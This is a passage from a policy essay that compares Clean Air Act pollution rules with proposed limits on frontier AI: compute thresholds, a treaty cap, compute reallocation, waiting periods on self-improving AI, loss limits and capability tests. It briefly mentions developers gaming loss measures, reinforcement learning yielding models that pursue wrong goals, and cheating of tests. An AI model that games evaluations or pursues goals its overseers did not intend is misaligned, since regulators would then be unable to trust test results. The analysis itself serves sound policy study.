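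The late designations delay every later step. Areas that fail the standard have until the end of the sixth calendar year after designation to meet it, so a designation in 2027 moves the deadline from 2032 to 2033. State plans will be due around August 2028. Because the standard uses a three-year average, readings from 2031 will count towards the result in 2033. States will therefore have less than two and a half years between submitting a plan and needing clean air.

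Some areas will miss that date as well. EPA then reclassifies them from "Moderate" to "Serious", which brings stricter planning requirements and a new deadline at the end of the tenth year, in this case 2037. EPA can extend that deadline by up to five years. In June 2026, EPA's *Attainment Date Extension for the South Coast, California* (2026) proposed giving the Los Angeles area until the end of 2030 to meet the old limit of 12, about 18 years after EPA set it. The San Joaquin Valley, also in California, is further behind. EPA's *Air Plan Approval and Attainment Date Extension* (2024) gave it more time to meet the 1997 standard.

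Babich (2018), in *Back to the Basics of Antipollution Law*, adds up the deadlines Congress set in 1970 and finds that the whole sequence, from listing a pollutant to meeting the standard, was supposed to take less than ten years, even with every extension. States had nine months to write a plan.

An ambient standard at least makes the failure visible, because some agency has to keep explaining why the air around Los Angeles is still bad. But an AI regulator on the same timetable would in 2033 be enforcing a judgment it began to form about the models of 2021.

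### Limits set directly on sources

The technology-based limits in the Clean Air Act apply directly to plants. *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards* (Morag-Levine, 2024) sorts such limits into those that are the same everywhere and those that vary with local air quality.

| Limit | Who has to meet it | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| New source performance standard (1970) | New and modified plants in listed industries, everywhere | The best system that is adequately demonstrated, taking account of cost |
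| Best available control technology (1977) | Large new and modified plants where the air meets the standard | Set case by case, but at least as strict as the new source standard |
| Lowest achievable emission rate (1977) | Large new and modified plants where the air fails | The strictest limit in any state plan or achieved in practice |
| Reasonably available control technology (1977) | Existing plants where the air fails | What is reasonable given cost and feasibility |
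| Maximum achievable control technology (1990) | Large sources of toxic pollutants, everywhere | What the best-performing plants already achieve |

Congress added the first of these, a minimum standard for new plants everywhere, to fix a problem that the ambient standards had created. If strict controls apply only in polluted areas, a company can avoid them by building somewhere clean. Labour unions feared that factories would leave the industrial North for the less polluted and less unionized South. The minimum standard reduced the incentive to move and kept pollution in clean areas from rising to the ambient limit.

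The minimum is fairly low because EPA has to show that an entire industry can achieve it, whatever the local climate or water supply. An EPA official described it in 1987 as the "least common denominator". A technology that works at one advanced plant may not qualify.

The case-by-case standard was supposed to be stricter than the national minimum, but how much stricter depended on who had the burden of proof. At first, the company proposed a technology and the permitting authority had to justify anything stricter. Most permits ended up at or near the minimum. In 1987 EPA reversed the burden without any change to the statute. The starting point became the most stringent technology available, and the company had to show why it could not use it. Regulators who require AI developers to use the best available safeguards would also have to decide who carries the burden of proof, and that decision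 could matter more than how they define "best".

The table also has a gap, because no federal technology standard for the six common pollutants applies to an existing plant in an area that meets the ambient standard. An old plant can therefore run for decades with controls that regulators would not approve today, and its owner has a reason to keep it running instead of replacing it. The European Union, by contrast, expects existing plants to eventually meet the same requirements as new ones or shut down.

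### The 1990 rewrite for toxic pollutants

Toxic air pollutants come closest to a before-and-after test of the two approaches, because Congress first tried a health-based rule for them and then abandoned it. These pollutants can cause cancer or other serious illness, often in very small amounts and mostly close to the source.

The 1970 Clean Air Act required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants one by one and set a limit for each that would protect health with "an ample margin of safety". In 20 years EPA listed eight, out of hundreds of candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) names the eight as beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, asbestos, benzene, radionuclides, arsenic and coke oven emissions. By 1990 EPA had finished standards for all of them except coke oven emissions.

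Like PM2.5, many of these substances have no known safe concentration. An ample margin of safety, taken literally, would then require a limit of zero, which would close the plant. EPA still set a standard above zero for PM2.5, probably because an ambient standard gives the states years to decide who pays, whereas a health-based limit on a source immediately affects an identifiable factory and its workers, which makes the cost much harder to ignore.

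In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the law itself and told EPA to regulate industries instead of substances. A major source is a plant that emits at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of any combination. It has to meet a limit based on what similar plants already do. The minimum stringency, known as the floor, works like this:

- For new plants, it is the level achieved by the best-controlled similar source.
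- For existing plants in a category with at least 30 sources, it is the average of the best-performing 12 per cent.
- For existing plants in a smaller category, it is the average of the best five.

Suppose an industry has 50 plants, and the cleanest 12 per cent, six plants, emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 grams of a toxic metal per ton of product. The floor for existing plants is the average of those six, 3 grams, and the floor for new plants is the lowest, 2 grams. An existing plant that emits 10 grams has to get down to 3, and EPA does not have to prove that anybody nearby is ill. After considering cost, EPA can set a limit stricter than the floor, but it cannot set a looser one.

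The new approach produced standards much faster. EPA has since issued them for more than 100 categories of source, including refineries, chemical plants and steel mills, compared with seven standards in 20 years under the old approach. These figures don't measure illnesses avoided, but the earlier one is so low that the comparison is still useful.

A floor of this kind depends on some firms already doing well. If no company in an industry has installed controls, a floor based on the best 12 per cent will be weak. The problem would be worse for frontier AI, which has so few developers that the best five would be most of the industry. The floor would then be close to the average of current practice, and each company would know that improving its own safeguards would raise the floor it had to meet.

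The tonnage threshold has led to a dispute over whether a plant can leave the strict standard by cutting its emissions. Under EPA's 1995 policy, a plant that became subject to the standard stayed subject to it, even if its emissions later fell below 10 tons. EPA dropped the policy in 2018 and brought back a version for seven especially persistent pollutants in 2024, but Congress repealed that version in 2025. Supporters of the repeal said that plants now have a reason to cut their emissions below the threshold. Opponents said that a plant that does so can switch to a weaker standard and let its emissions rise again. Both effects seem likely, so regulators who set a threshold have to choose between encouraging the cuts and preventing the later increases.

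Congress kept part of the health test. Within eight years of issuing one of these standards, EPA must check the residual risk. In practice, the one-in-a-million trigger has become the bottom of a range. Under an approach EPA first used for benzene in 1989, it must eliminate risks above 1 in 10,000 and has discretion between that figure and the trigger, where it may also consider cost and feasibility. Babich objects that this lets EPA consider cost indirectly and leaves people exposed to significant risks, which is hard to deny when the top of the range is 100 times the bottom.

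EPA does the health check only once for each standard. It reviews the technology at least every eight years, but the law does not automatically require another health check if new research finds that a chemical is more dangerous than people thought. EPA never does a health check for smaller sources that follow the weaker standard.

Even so, the 1990 law sensibly requires the available reductions first and a review afterwards of whether they were enough. In 1970 Senator Edmund Muskie, the main author of the Clean Air Act, worried that limits based on feasible technology would not protect health. But over the next twenty years, the opposite approach, a demanding health test, protected hardly anyone.

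### Taking lead out of petrol

Restrictions on lead in petrol are the classic example of an input limit. Oil companies added lead to make engines run better, and cars released it in their exhaust. According to an *Asterisk* magazine article on the environmental laws of the 1970s, EPA required refiners to start producing unleaded petrol in 1973, and new cars had to use it from the 1975 model year. Over the following years, EPA also reduced the amount of lead allowed in the leaded petrol that older cars still burned.

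Small refineries found this expensive, so EPA let refiners trade. For example, with a limit of 1 gram a gallon, a refinery that reached 0.6 would earn a credit of 0.4 for each gallon, which it could save for later or sell to a refinery still at 1.4. The average stays at 1 gram, and refineries that can cut cheaply do so early. Trading suits a fuel additive because petrol from each refinery ends up in cars over a wide area. It would suit the three sources in the invented town less well, since a ton from the depot adds three times as much at the monitor as a ton from the power station.

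The average concentration of lead in the blood of American children fell by 95 per cent between 1978 and 2016. The decline is the combined effect of several rules. The government limited lead in petrol, restricted lead paint in federal housing from 1971 and banned the sale of lead paint for homes in 1978. Lead is also one of the six pollutants with an ambient standard.

Limiting the lead in petrol worked partly because lead does not burn away in an engine, so reducing it in the fuel reduces it in the exhaust roughly in proportion. There were also far fewer refineries than cars, and inspectors could test petrol samples instead of cars on the road. Carmakers needed unleaded fuel anyway, because lead ruins catalytic converters. Training compute also has few suppliers to check, but it is not as closely linked to harm.

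### What each design achieved

Since 1970 the American economy has more than quadrupled, while emissions of particulate matter and five other common pollutants have fallen by more than 75 per cent, according to a presentation by EPA (2024). We cannot tell from this total which kind of rule caused the decline, because ambient standards, new source standards, vehicle standards and fuel rules all applied at the same time, and some dirty industry would have closed or modernized without any of them.

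EPA's projection for the 2024 standard comes closer to separating them. The American Lung Association's *Clearing the Air* reports that, of the counties that might fail the new limit of 9, EPA expected the vast majority to meet it by 2032 through pollution cuts already under way. Those cuts came largely from federal spending and national rules for vehicles, power stations and factories. In most of these counties, the state plan would therefore have needed to add little, and the ambient standard would have served mainly as a check on whether the other rules were enough.

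The projection assumed that the other rules would stay. EPA had also expected help from a stricter rule on power stations, which it issued in 2024 with a tighter limit on particles from coal plants and repealed in 2026. If enough such rules are removed, the states will have to find the missing reductions themselves, because the ambient limit of 9 remains. An argument for having both kinds of rule is that a government would have to remove both to weaken pollution control.

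In 1990 Congress combined the two approaches to reduce acid rain. It capped the total sulphur dioxide that power stations could release, gave each plant allowances and let the plants trade them. The aim was to cut annual emissions by ten million tons from their 1980 level. A 2005 analysis cited by Asterisk put the benefits at $122 billion a year and the costs at about $3 billion, less than half of what forecasters had expected in 1990. Like an ambient standard, the programme set a total for all polluters together, but it measured emissions at the chimney, so nobody had to trace the sulphur that fell on a lake back to a particular plant.

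### The dispute over uniform limits

In 1985 the American legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart attacked uniform technology-based limits in the *Stanford Law Review*, comparing their faults to those of "Soviet-style central planning". In a 1988 follow-up, which Morag-Levine quotes, they wrote that such limits waste billions of dollars a year by ignoring differences between plants and between places. The steel mill in the invented town is the kind of case they had in mind. They favoured market incentives such as tradable permits.

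They also objected on democratic grounds that only engineers can follow a debate about the best scrubber, whereas voters can have an opinion on how clean the air should be. Morag-Levine finds this argument rather thin because air quality standards and trading schemes are complicated too. The 2024 dispute over PM2.5 supports that view, since the choice between 9 and 10 depended on mean concentrations in health studies and the placement of monitors, which are hardly easier for voters to follow than scrubbers.

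Howard Latin, another law professor, defended uniform limits in the same journal in 1985. *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* argued that critics were comparing how uniform limits worked in practice with how tailored ones might work in theory. Tailoring a limit to each place takes information that agencies do not have, and it gives companies more facts to dispute in court. Uniform limits are cruder, but they may clean the air more because they can take effect while tailored ones are still in litigation.

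The record supports Latin on toxic pollutants, where the health-based approach produced seven standards in 20 years, and Ackerman and Stewart on acid rain, where trading cost much less than expected. The two results are compatible because the acid rain programme did not tailor anything to local conditions. A ton of sulphur dioxide used up one allowance wherever it came from, so regulators needed little information. Trading also needs a reliable count of each plant's emissions, and any source limit fails if the source can cheat the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

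Morag-Levine asks why Americans have been so suspicious of uniform limits, without taking a side on which approach works better. President Lyndon Johnson proposed national emission standards in 1967. Congress rejected them after opposition from industry, and Muskie's committee objected to treating a plant in New York like one in the middle of Death Valley. Britain's chief pollution inspector had made nearly the same point in 1872, about a manufacturer in a deserted part of the country. Morag-Levine traces both remarks to the common law of nuisance, under which a neighbour had to prove harm before a court would act and the standard depended on the neighbourhood. France and Germany had no such attachment to nuisance law, and required permits with standard controls from the nineteenth century onwards.

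Morag-Levine claims only that legal tradition influenced the choice, alongside economic and political interests, and the coal industry's influence in Congress may be enough to explain the 1967 vote. But the history weakens the idea that Americans chose location-based standards because they compared the options and found these the most rational. The local approach also makes more sense for smoke than for AI, because a factory in Death Valley has few neighbours to harm, while a model on a server there can reach anyone with an internet connection.

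## Limits and thresholds on training compute

The formula for estimating training compute fits on the back of an envelope, which is part of its appeal to regulators.

### Estimating a training run

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, help to produce the model's prediction of the next token. The other four work out how the parameter should change to improve the prediction. The total is therefore roughly

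C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union sets its training compute threshold at 10^25 operations, and California sets its at 10^26. This model's training compute is 3.6 times the European threshold but only about a third of the Californian one.

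Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model well over the European threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, so the formula seems to work.

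An outsider who does not know N or D can estimate training compute from the chips instead. An Nvidia H100, the successor to the A100, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, because chips are sometimes idle until data arrives or other chips finish. Then 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and training the 200-billion-parameter model takes 104 days. A cloud company that rented out the chips could make this estimate from its billing records.

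The two methods won't agree exactly, because the formula covers only pre-training and the cloud company's bill may include failed experiments. Developers using the formula have to add reinforcement learning and other later stages. An error of 30 per cent hardly matters for a model at 3.6 × 10^25, but it would matter a lot for one at 9 × 10^24.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer may argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may apply the same rules to a model below it. The Commission can change the threshold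 without new legislation, but it does not appear to have done so.

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Newsom signed it in 2025, a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. A company that has trained such a model must publish a report with each new frontier model it releases. If the company also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then check the claims. SB 53 does not forbid anyone to train or release a model of any size.

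New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure, and Illinois has passed a law modeled on California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), groups the three states' laws together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the New York and California laws put duties only on developers. The bill Newsom vetoed would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power.

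California's legislators deliberately made the law narrow. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they responded to critics by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. The last change may prove the most important, because only the legislature can now update the definitions, although a state department reviews them every year and recommends changes. The EU's rule is more cautious because its compute threshold is ten times lower and easier to change.

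### A ban above 10^24

All these figures are thresholds, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a cap. They want to delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to control it, which they think could take decades. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring. Below 10^22, there would be no restrictions.

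The table lists these compute levels alongside those already in law. The times assume 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, and the costs assume a rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

| Training compute | Time | Cost | What the line does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 42 minutes | $21,000 | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring above this |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | $2.1 million | Draft treaty: ban above this |
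| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | $21 million | EU AI Act: testing and risk reduction above this |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | $210 million | California: transparency duties above this |

The cap is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 used four times as much compute as the cap allows, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025, used slightly more than that. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones above the cap. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low number because setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

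A separate limit supports the cap by barring anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. On the same assumptions as in the table, 16 chips would need only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so an unmonitored group could break the approval rule fairly easily. Breaking the ban would require 10^24 FLOP, which would take the same chips about five years, too long to be useful.

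The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise let models improve without more compute. The research restriction is the hardest part to accept and probably the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they must rely on interviews and whistleblowers to learn what researchers are thinking about. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

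A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would set a limit even earlier in the chain, with a moratorium on new data centres. This would slow the growth of computing power without requiring anyone to measure training runs. But companies could still use their existing data centres for any purpose, including their largest models, and could build new ones abroad. A moratorium would also restrict computing for a hospital's transcription service as heavily as for frontier research. It may still have better political prospects than the treaty, since Parekh notes that candidates for governor who promised tougher data-centre rules won in several states in November.

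### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes that companies keep their chips but use less of their compute for making AI more capable. In its example, a company that isn't limiting its capabilities research spends 66 per cent of its compute on that research and 19 per cent on serving customers. After the change, those shares are 20 and 51 per cent. The company gives up some progress but has more to sell, so this costs it much less than switching the chips off.

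The company logs every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the person or program responsible and the code or data involved. It then converts chip-hours on different kinds of chip to a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the share of compute that went to each, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work. An outside auditor checks the figures.

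The weak point is sorting the jobs, because some research, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, can make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen accept that they have no crisp definition, so they count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This prevents a company from relabelling capabilities research as safety research, but it also means that some of the safety work a slowdown is supposed to make time for counts against the same allowance. They think the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown if a company wanted to cheat, but that extra measures could bring the error down to about 6 per cent.

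A limit on the share of compute used for research also gets looser as the company grows. Cutting the share from 66 per cent to 20 per cent reduces research compute by 70 per cent at first, but once the company has 3.3 times as many chips, 20 per cent of the new total is as much compute as 66 per cent of the old one. For a company that expected its computing power to triple within a year or two, the limit would delay research by only about that long. Regulators could fix this by limiting the amount of research compute instead of the share, as the acid rain programme did with tons of sulphur dioxide.

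Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a limit of this kind because, according to Parekh, they reward a company for making its models safer, while a compute limit only slows it down. The criticism is fair, but rewarding safeguards requires someone who can tell whether they work.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

In his second essay, Amodei also proposes a limit based on time instead of compute. The fourth of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary version of this limit.

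The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly a company produces new models. If each model takes 120 days to build and work on it cannot begin without the previous one, a 14-day wait adds 12 per cent to the cycle and a 90-day wait adds 75 per cent. If AI researchers shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same waits would add 47 per cent and 300 per cent. A waiting period of fixed length therefore has more effect as self-improvement speeds up, which is when people would most want it. These figures are upper limits, because a company can keep working with its older models during the wait.

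An auditor with access to the company's logs could easily check whether a new model had started research jobs before the 14-day wait was over. It is harder to define what counts as a new model, since developers can update a model in many small steps.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not enough. He reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks getting the risks that low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to control these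 systems, and if Lifland is right, 14 or even 90 days will make little difference.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, to be raised only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh points out that they propose no waiting period and no role for government, whereas Amodei wants Congress to create an agency that could stop a training run.

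### Why compute is attractive to regulators

Compute is useful to a regulator only if it is related to what models can do. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that more than a decade of evidence supports the scaling laws, which predict that more computing power produces greater general ability. The relation is loose enough that a small model can beat a larger one from two years earlier, but a company that wants to build the best model it can at a given time still has a strong reason to use a lot of compute.

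Very few firms make the necessary equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for the most advanced kind of chip printing, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre, and governments could stop production altogether if necessary. Regulators would have even fewer firms to oversee than they did when refineries had to take lead out of petrol.

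Finding chips that companies have already bought is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips but located only 15 per cent of the total. That search covered only large sites and public sources, so an intelligence agency would presumably do better. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

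In the table, a data centre of 10,000 H100s takes 289 days to reach California's threshold but three days to reach the treaty's cap, and one a tenth of the size could reach the cap in a month. High thresholds are therefore much easier to enforce than low ones. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that if dangerous models come to need less compute, monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips can still work, but finding hidden facilities becomes intractable. The treaty would work best if governments adopted it while most large clusters were still easy to find.

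Transparency thresholds depend much less on detection than caps do. A company that sells a model to millions of people can't hide that the model exists, and California can fine it for a false statement. A developer that exceeds a cap, however, has a reason to keep the whole project secret.

### How quickly a fixed line goes stale

Lead in petrol does as much harm per gram in one decade as in the next. A FLOP, by contrast, buys more ability each year, because developers find better algorithms and better data. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor g every year, then after t years it is

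C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, about what Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024. The same ability would need 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The table shows how long the compute needed takes to fall below each of the lower thresholds at this rate and at slower and faster ones.

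| Fall in compute needed per year | Falls to the EU line (10^25) after | Falls to the treaty's cap (10^24) after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would almost immediately fail to catch models with the ability. Even the treaty's cap, which is a hundred times lower, would work for only about four years at the middle rate, which is why its drafters also wanted limits on research. The middle rate may also be too slow for 2026. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's measurements of how well its models learn from text show a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so.

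Over time, a fixed threshold also catches too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Most of them will not be at the frontier by then. A regulator with a small staff would have to divide its attention among dozens of unremarkable models, while a few efficient ones stayed below the threshold.

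Raising a compute threshold reduces the number of models it covers but exempts more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Kumar and Manning consider a relative threshold, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. On their median forecast, this would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants to monitor the most advanced models, whatever they can do, but not one who wants to control a particular ability, such as help with bioweapons, because the threshold would rise while the compute needed for that ability fell.

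An agency that could revise the threshold every six months would avoid some of these problems. The European Commission has something close to that power but has not used it.

### Replacing compute with a measure of learning

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, this kind of limit does not become outdated as algorithms improve, because better algorithms also reduce the loss. A company that learned to train twice as efficiently would reach the limit with half the compute.

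In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea on the company's behalf but listed three drawbacks. The first is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. These figures appear in a Chinese news report on his article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

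Kaplan's other two objections are about incentives. Developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no effort. A limit on pre-training alone would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another problem from the same article, that companies could use the time gained to find better training methods.

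Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but Larsen and colleagues do not, and they also think developers could game the measure. They still believe a loss limit would be better than nothing and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Their view seems about right. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is strong evidence against using loss alone, and equally strong evidence against any compute rule that covers only pre-training. California's law at least avoids that mistake by including the later stages of training.

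### Compute that the rules leave out

Even a rule that counts every stage of training can miss compute that went into another model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model picks up some of its abilities. Suppose a model with 20 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens written by the 200-billion-parameter model. By the formula, its training takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, 1/150 of the larger model's.

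Writing those tokens takes compute as well. A model that is only producing text does not have to adjust its parameters, so it needs two operations per parameter per token instead of six:

2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The smaller model's total is then about 10^24, more than four times the original figure but still a tenth of the European threshold. A regulator could also add the 3.6 × 10^25 that trained the larger model, but that would put the smaller model over the threshold, along with every other model, however weak, that learned from the same source. Neither method is satisfactory, because the ability the smaller model gains from the larger one is not proportional to any of these numbers.

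None of the rules count the compute used for inference. Once the large model has produced 90 trillion tokens, three times as many as it trained on, inference has used as much compute as training did. Leaving this out is sensible for most uses, since answering a million people's questions about cooking does not make a model more dangerous. But a user can also use a great deal of compute on one hard task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the compute limit in tests of AI agents changes how difficult a task they can complete. The institute had already found that modest limits understate what models can do in cybersecurity.

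The same model can therefore be harmless with little inference compute and worrying with a lot, although its training compute hasn't changed. A regulator could limit inference instead, but it would then have to monitor how customers use a model, which is much more intrusive than asking a developer for one figure. It would also lose some of the advantage of having few firms to regulate, because anyone who downloads a model can run it for longer.

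### The dispute over 10^25

These problems became a practical dispute on 30 November 2026. After Amodei appealed for legislation, David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP for federal safety rules. He said that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is about 100 times too low to single them out. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), smaller firms and independent developers would then have to pay for precautions designed for the most advanced systems, which rich companies could afford more easily.

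Sacks has a point about fixed costs, since a safety report costs roughly the same to write whether a company has 50 employees or 5,000. But a hobbyist would not spend $21 million on the chips for one training run, as the company in the table does. Most independent developers adapt models trained by others, and they would reach 10^25 only if the law counted the original developer's compute as theirs. The European Commission's guidelines address this by treating someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A federal law could do the same or copy California's revenue test.

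His figure of 10^27 soon looked doubtful as well. With Kaplan's article, Anthropic disclosed that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then confirmed on X that this includes reinforcement learning and the other later stages. He was describing most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's and McCandlish's statements both appear in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, infers that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

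If most Claude models are below 10^26, California's threshold misses most of a leading AI company's models. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but it would not have to report to the state on each of the others. A federal law with the same threshold would miss the same models. That would make 10^25 look much more reasonable than Sacks suggests, because a threshold meant to cover frontier models has to be below the compute they use, though 10^25 may not be low enough in 2028.

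California may have to deal with this first. In November the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would make the definition matter more, because a model below the threshold would escape substantive requirements as well as paperwork.

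The disclosure is a bigger problem for supporters of a treaty. As backslashN points out, many proposed international agreements assume that dangerous training runs need clusters too large to hide. On the assumptions used here, 10,000 H100s would need 289 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, long enough to give inspectors some chance of finding them. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 32 days by the end of 2028.

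## Limits on what a model does in tests

If the amount of computation used to train a model is becoming a worse predictor of what the model can do, a regulator can test the model instead. Regulators already do this with cars. A laboratory puts a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, then runs it through a fixed routine and measures the exhaust. The regulator can attribute the result to one manufacturer, see the benefit of a good catalytic converter, and act before the exhaust makes anyone ill.

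A limit on a model's behaviour in tests is the closest AI counterpart of an emission limit because it has the same advantages. The main difference is that an exhaust test measures the pollutant itself, while a model test produces answers and actions in a staged situation, from which somebody must infer what will happen outside the laboratory.

Limits on what a model does in tests come in two forms. A capability threshold concerns what the model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A safeguard limit concerns how often the model gives that help when asked, with its protections switched on.

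### Capability thresholds

An uplift trial measures how much dangerous help a model gives by comparing volunteers who use the model with others who have only the internet. If 3 out of 30 people complete a difficult laboratory plan without the model and 12 out of 30 complete it with the model, the model has quadrupled the success rate. A rule could require stronger safeguards when the increase exceeds a set threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei gives "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for Anthropic's strict biological safeguards.

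Companies write many of these thresholds themselves. Anthropic sets its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of them, for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for the changes, but thresholds that companies can change themselves don't inspire much confidence, just as exhaust limits wouldn't if carmakers could change them.

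The effect of a threshold also depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but that requirement cannot make a company stop if its framework contains no duty to do so.

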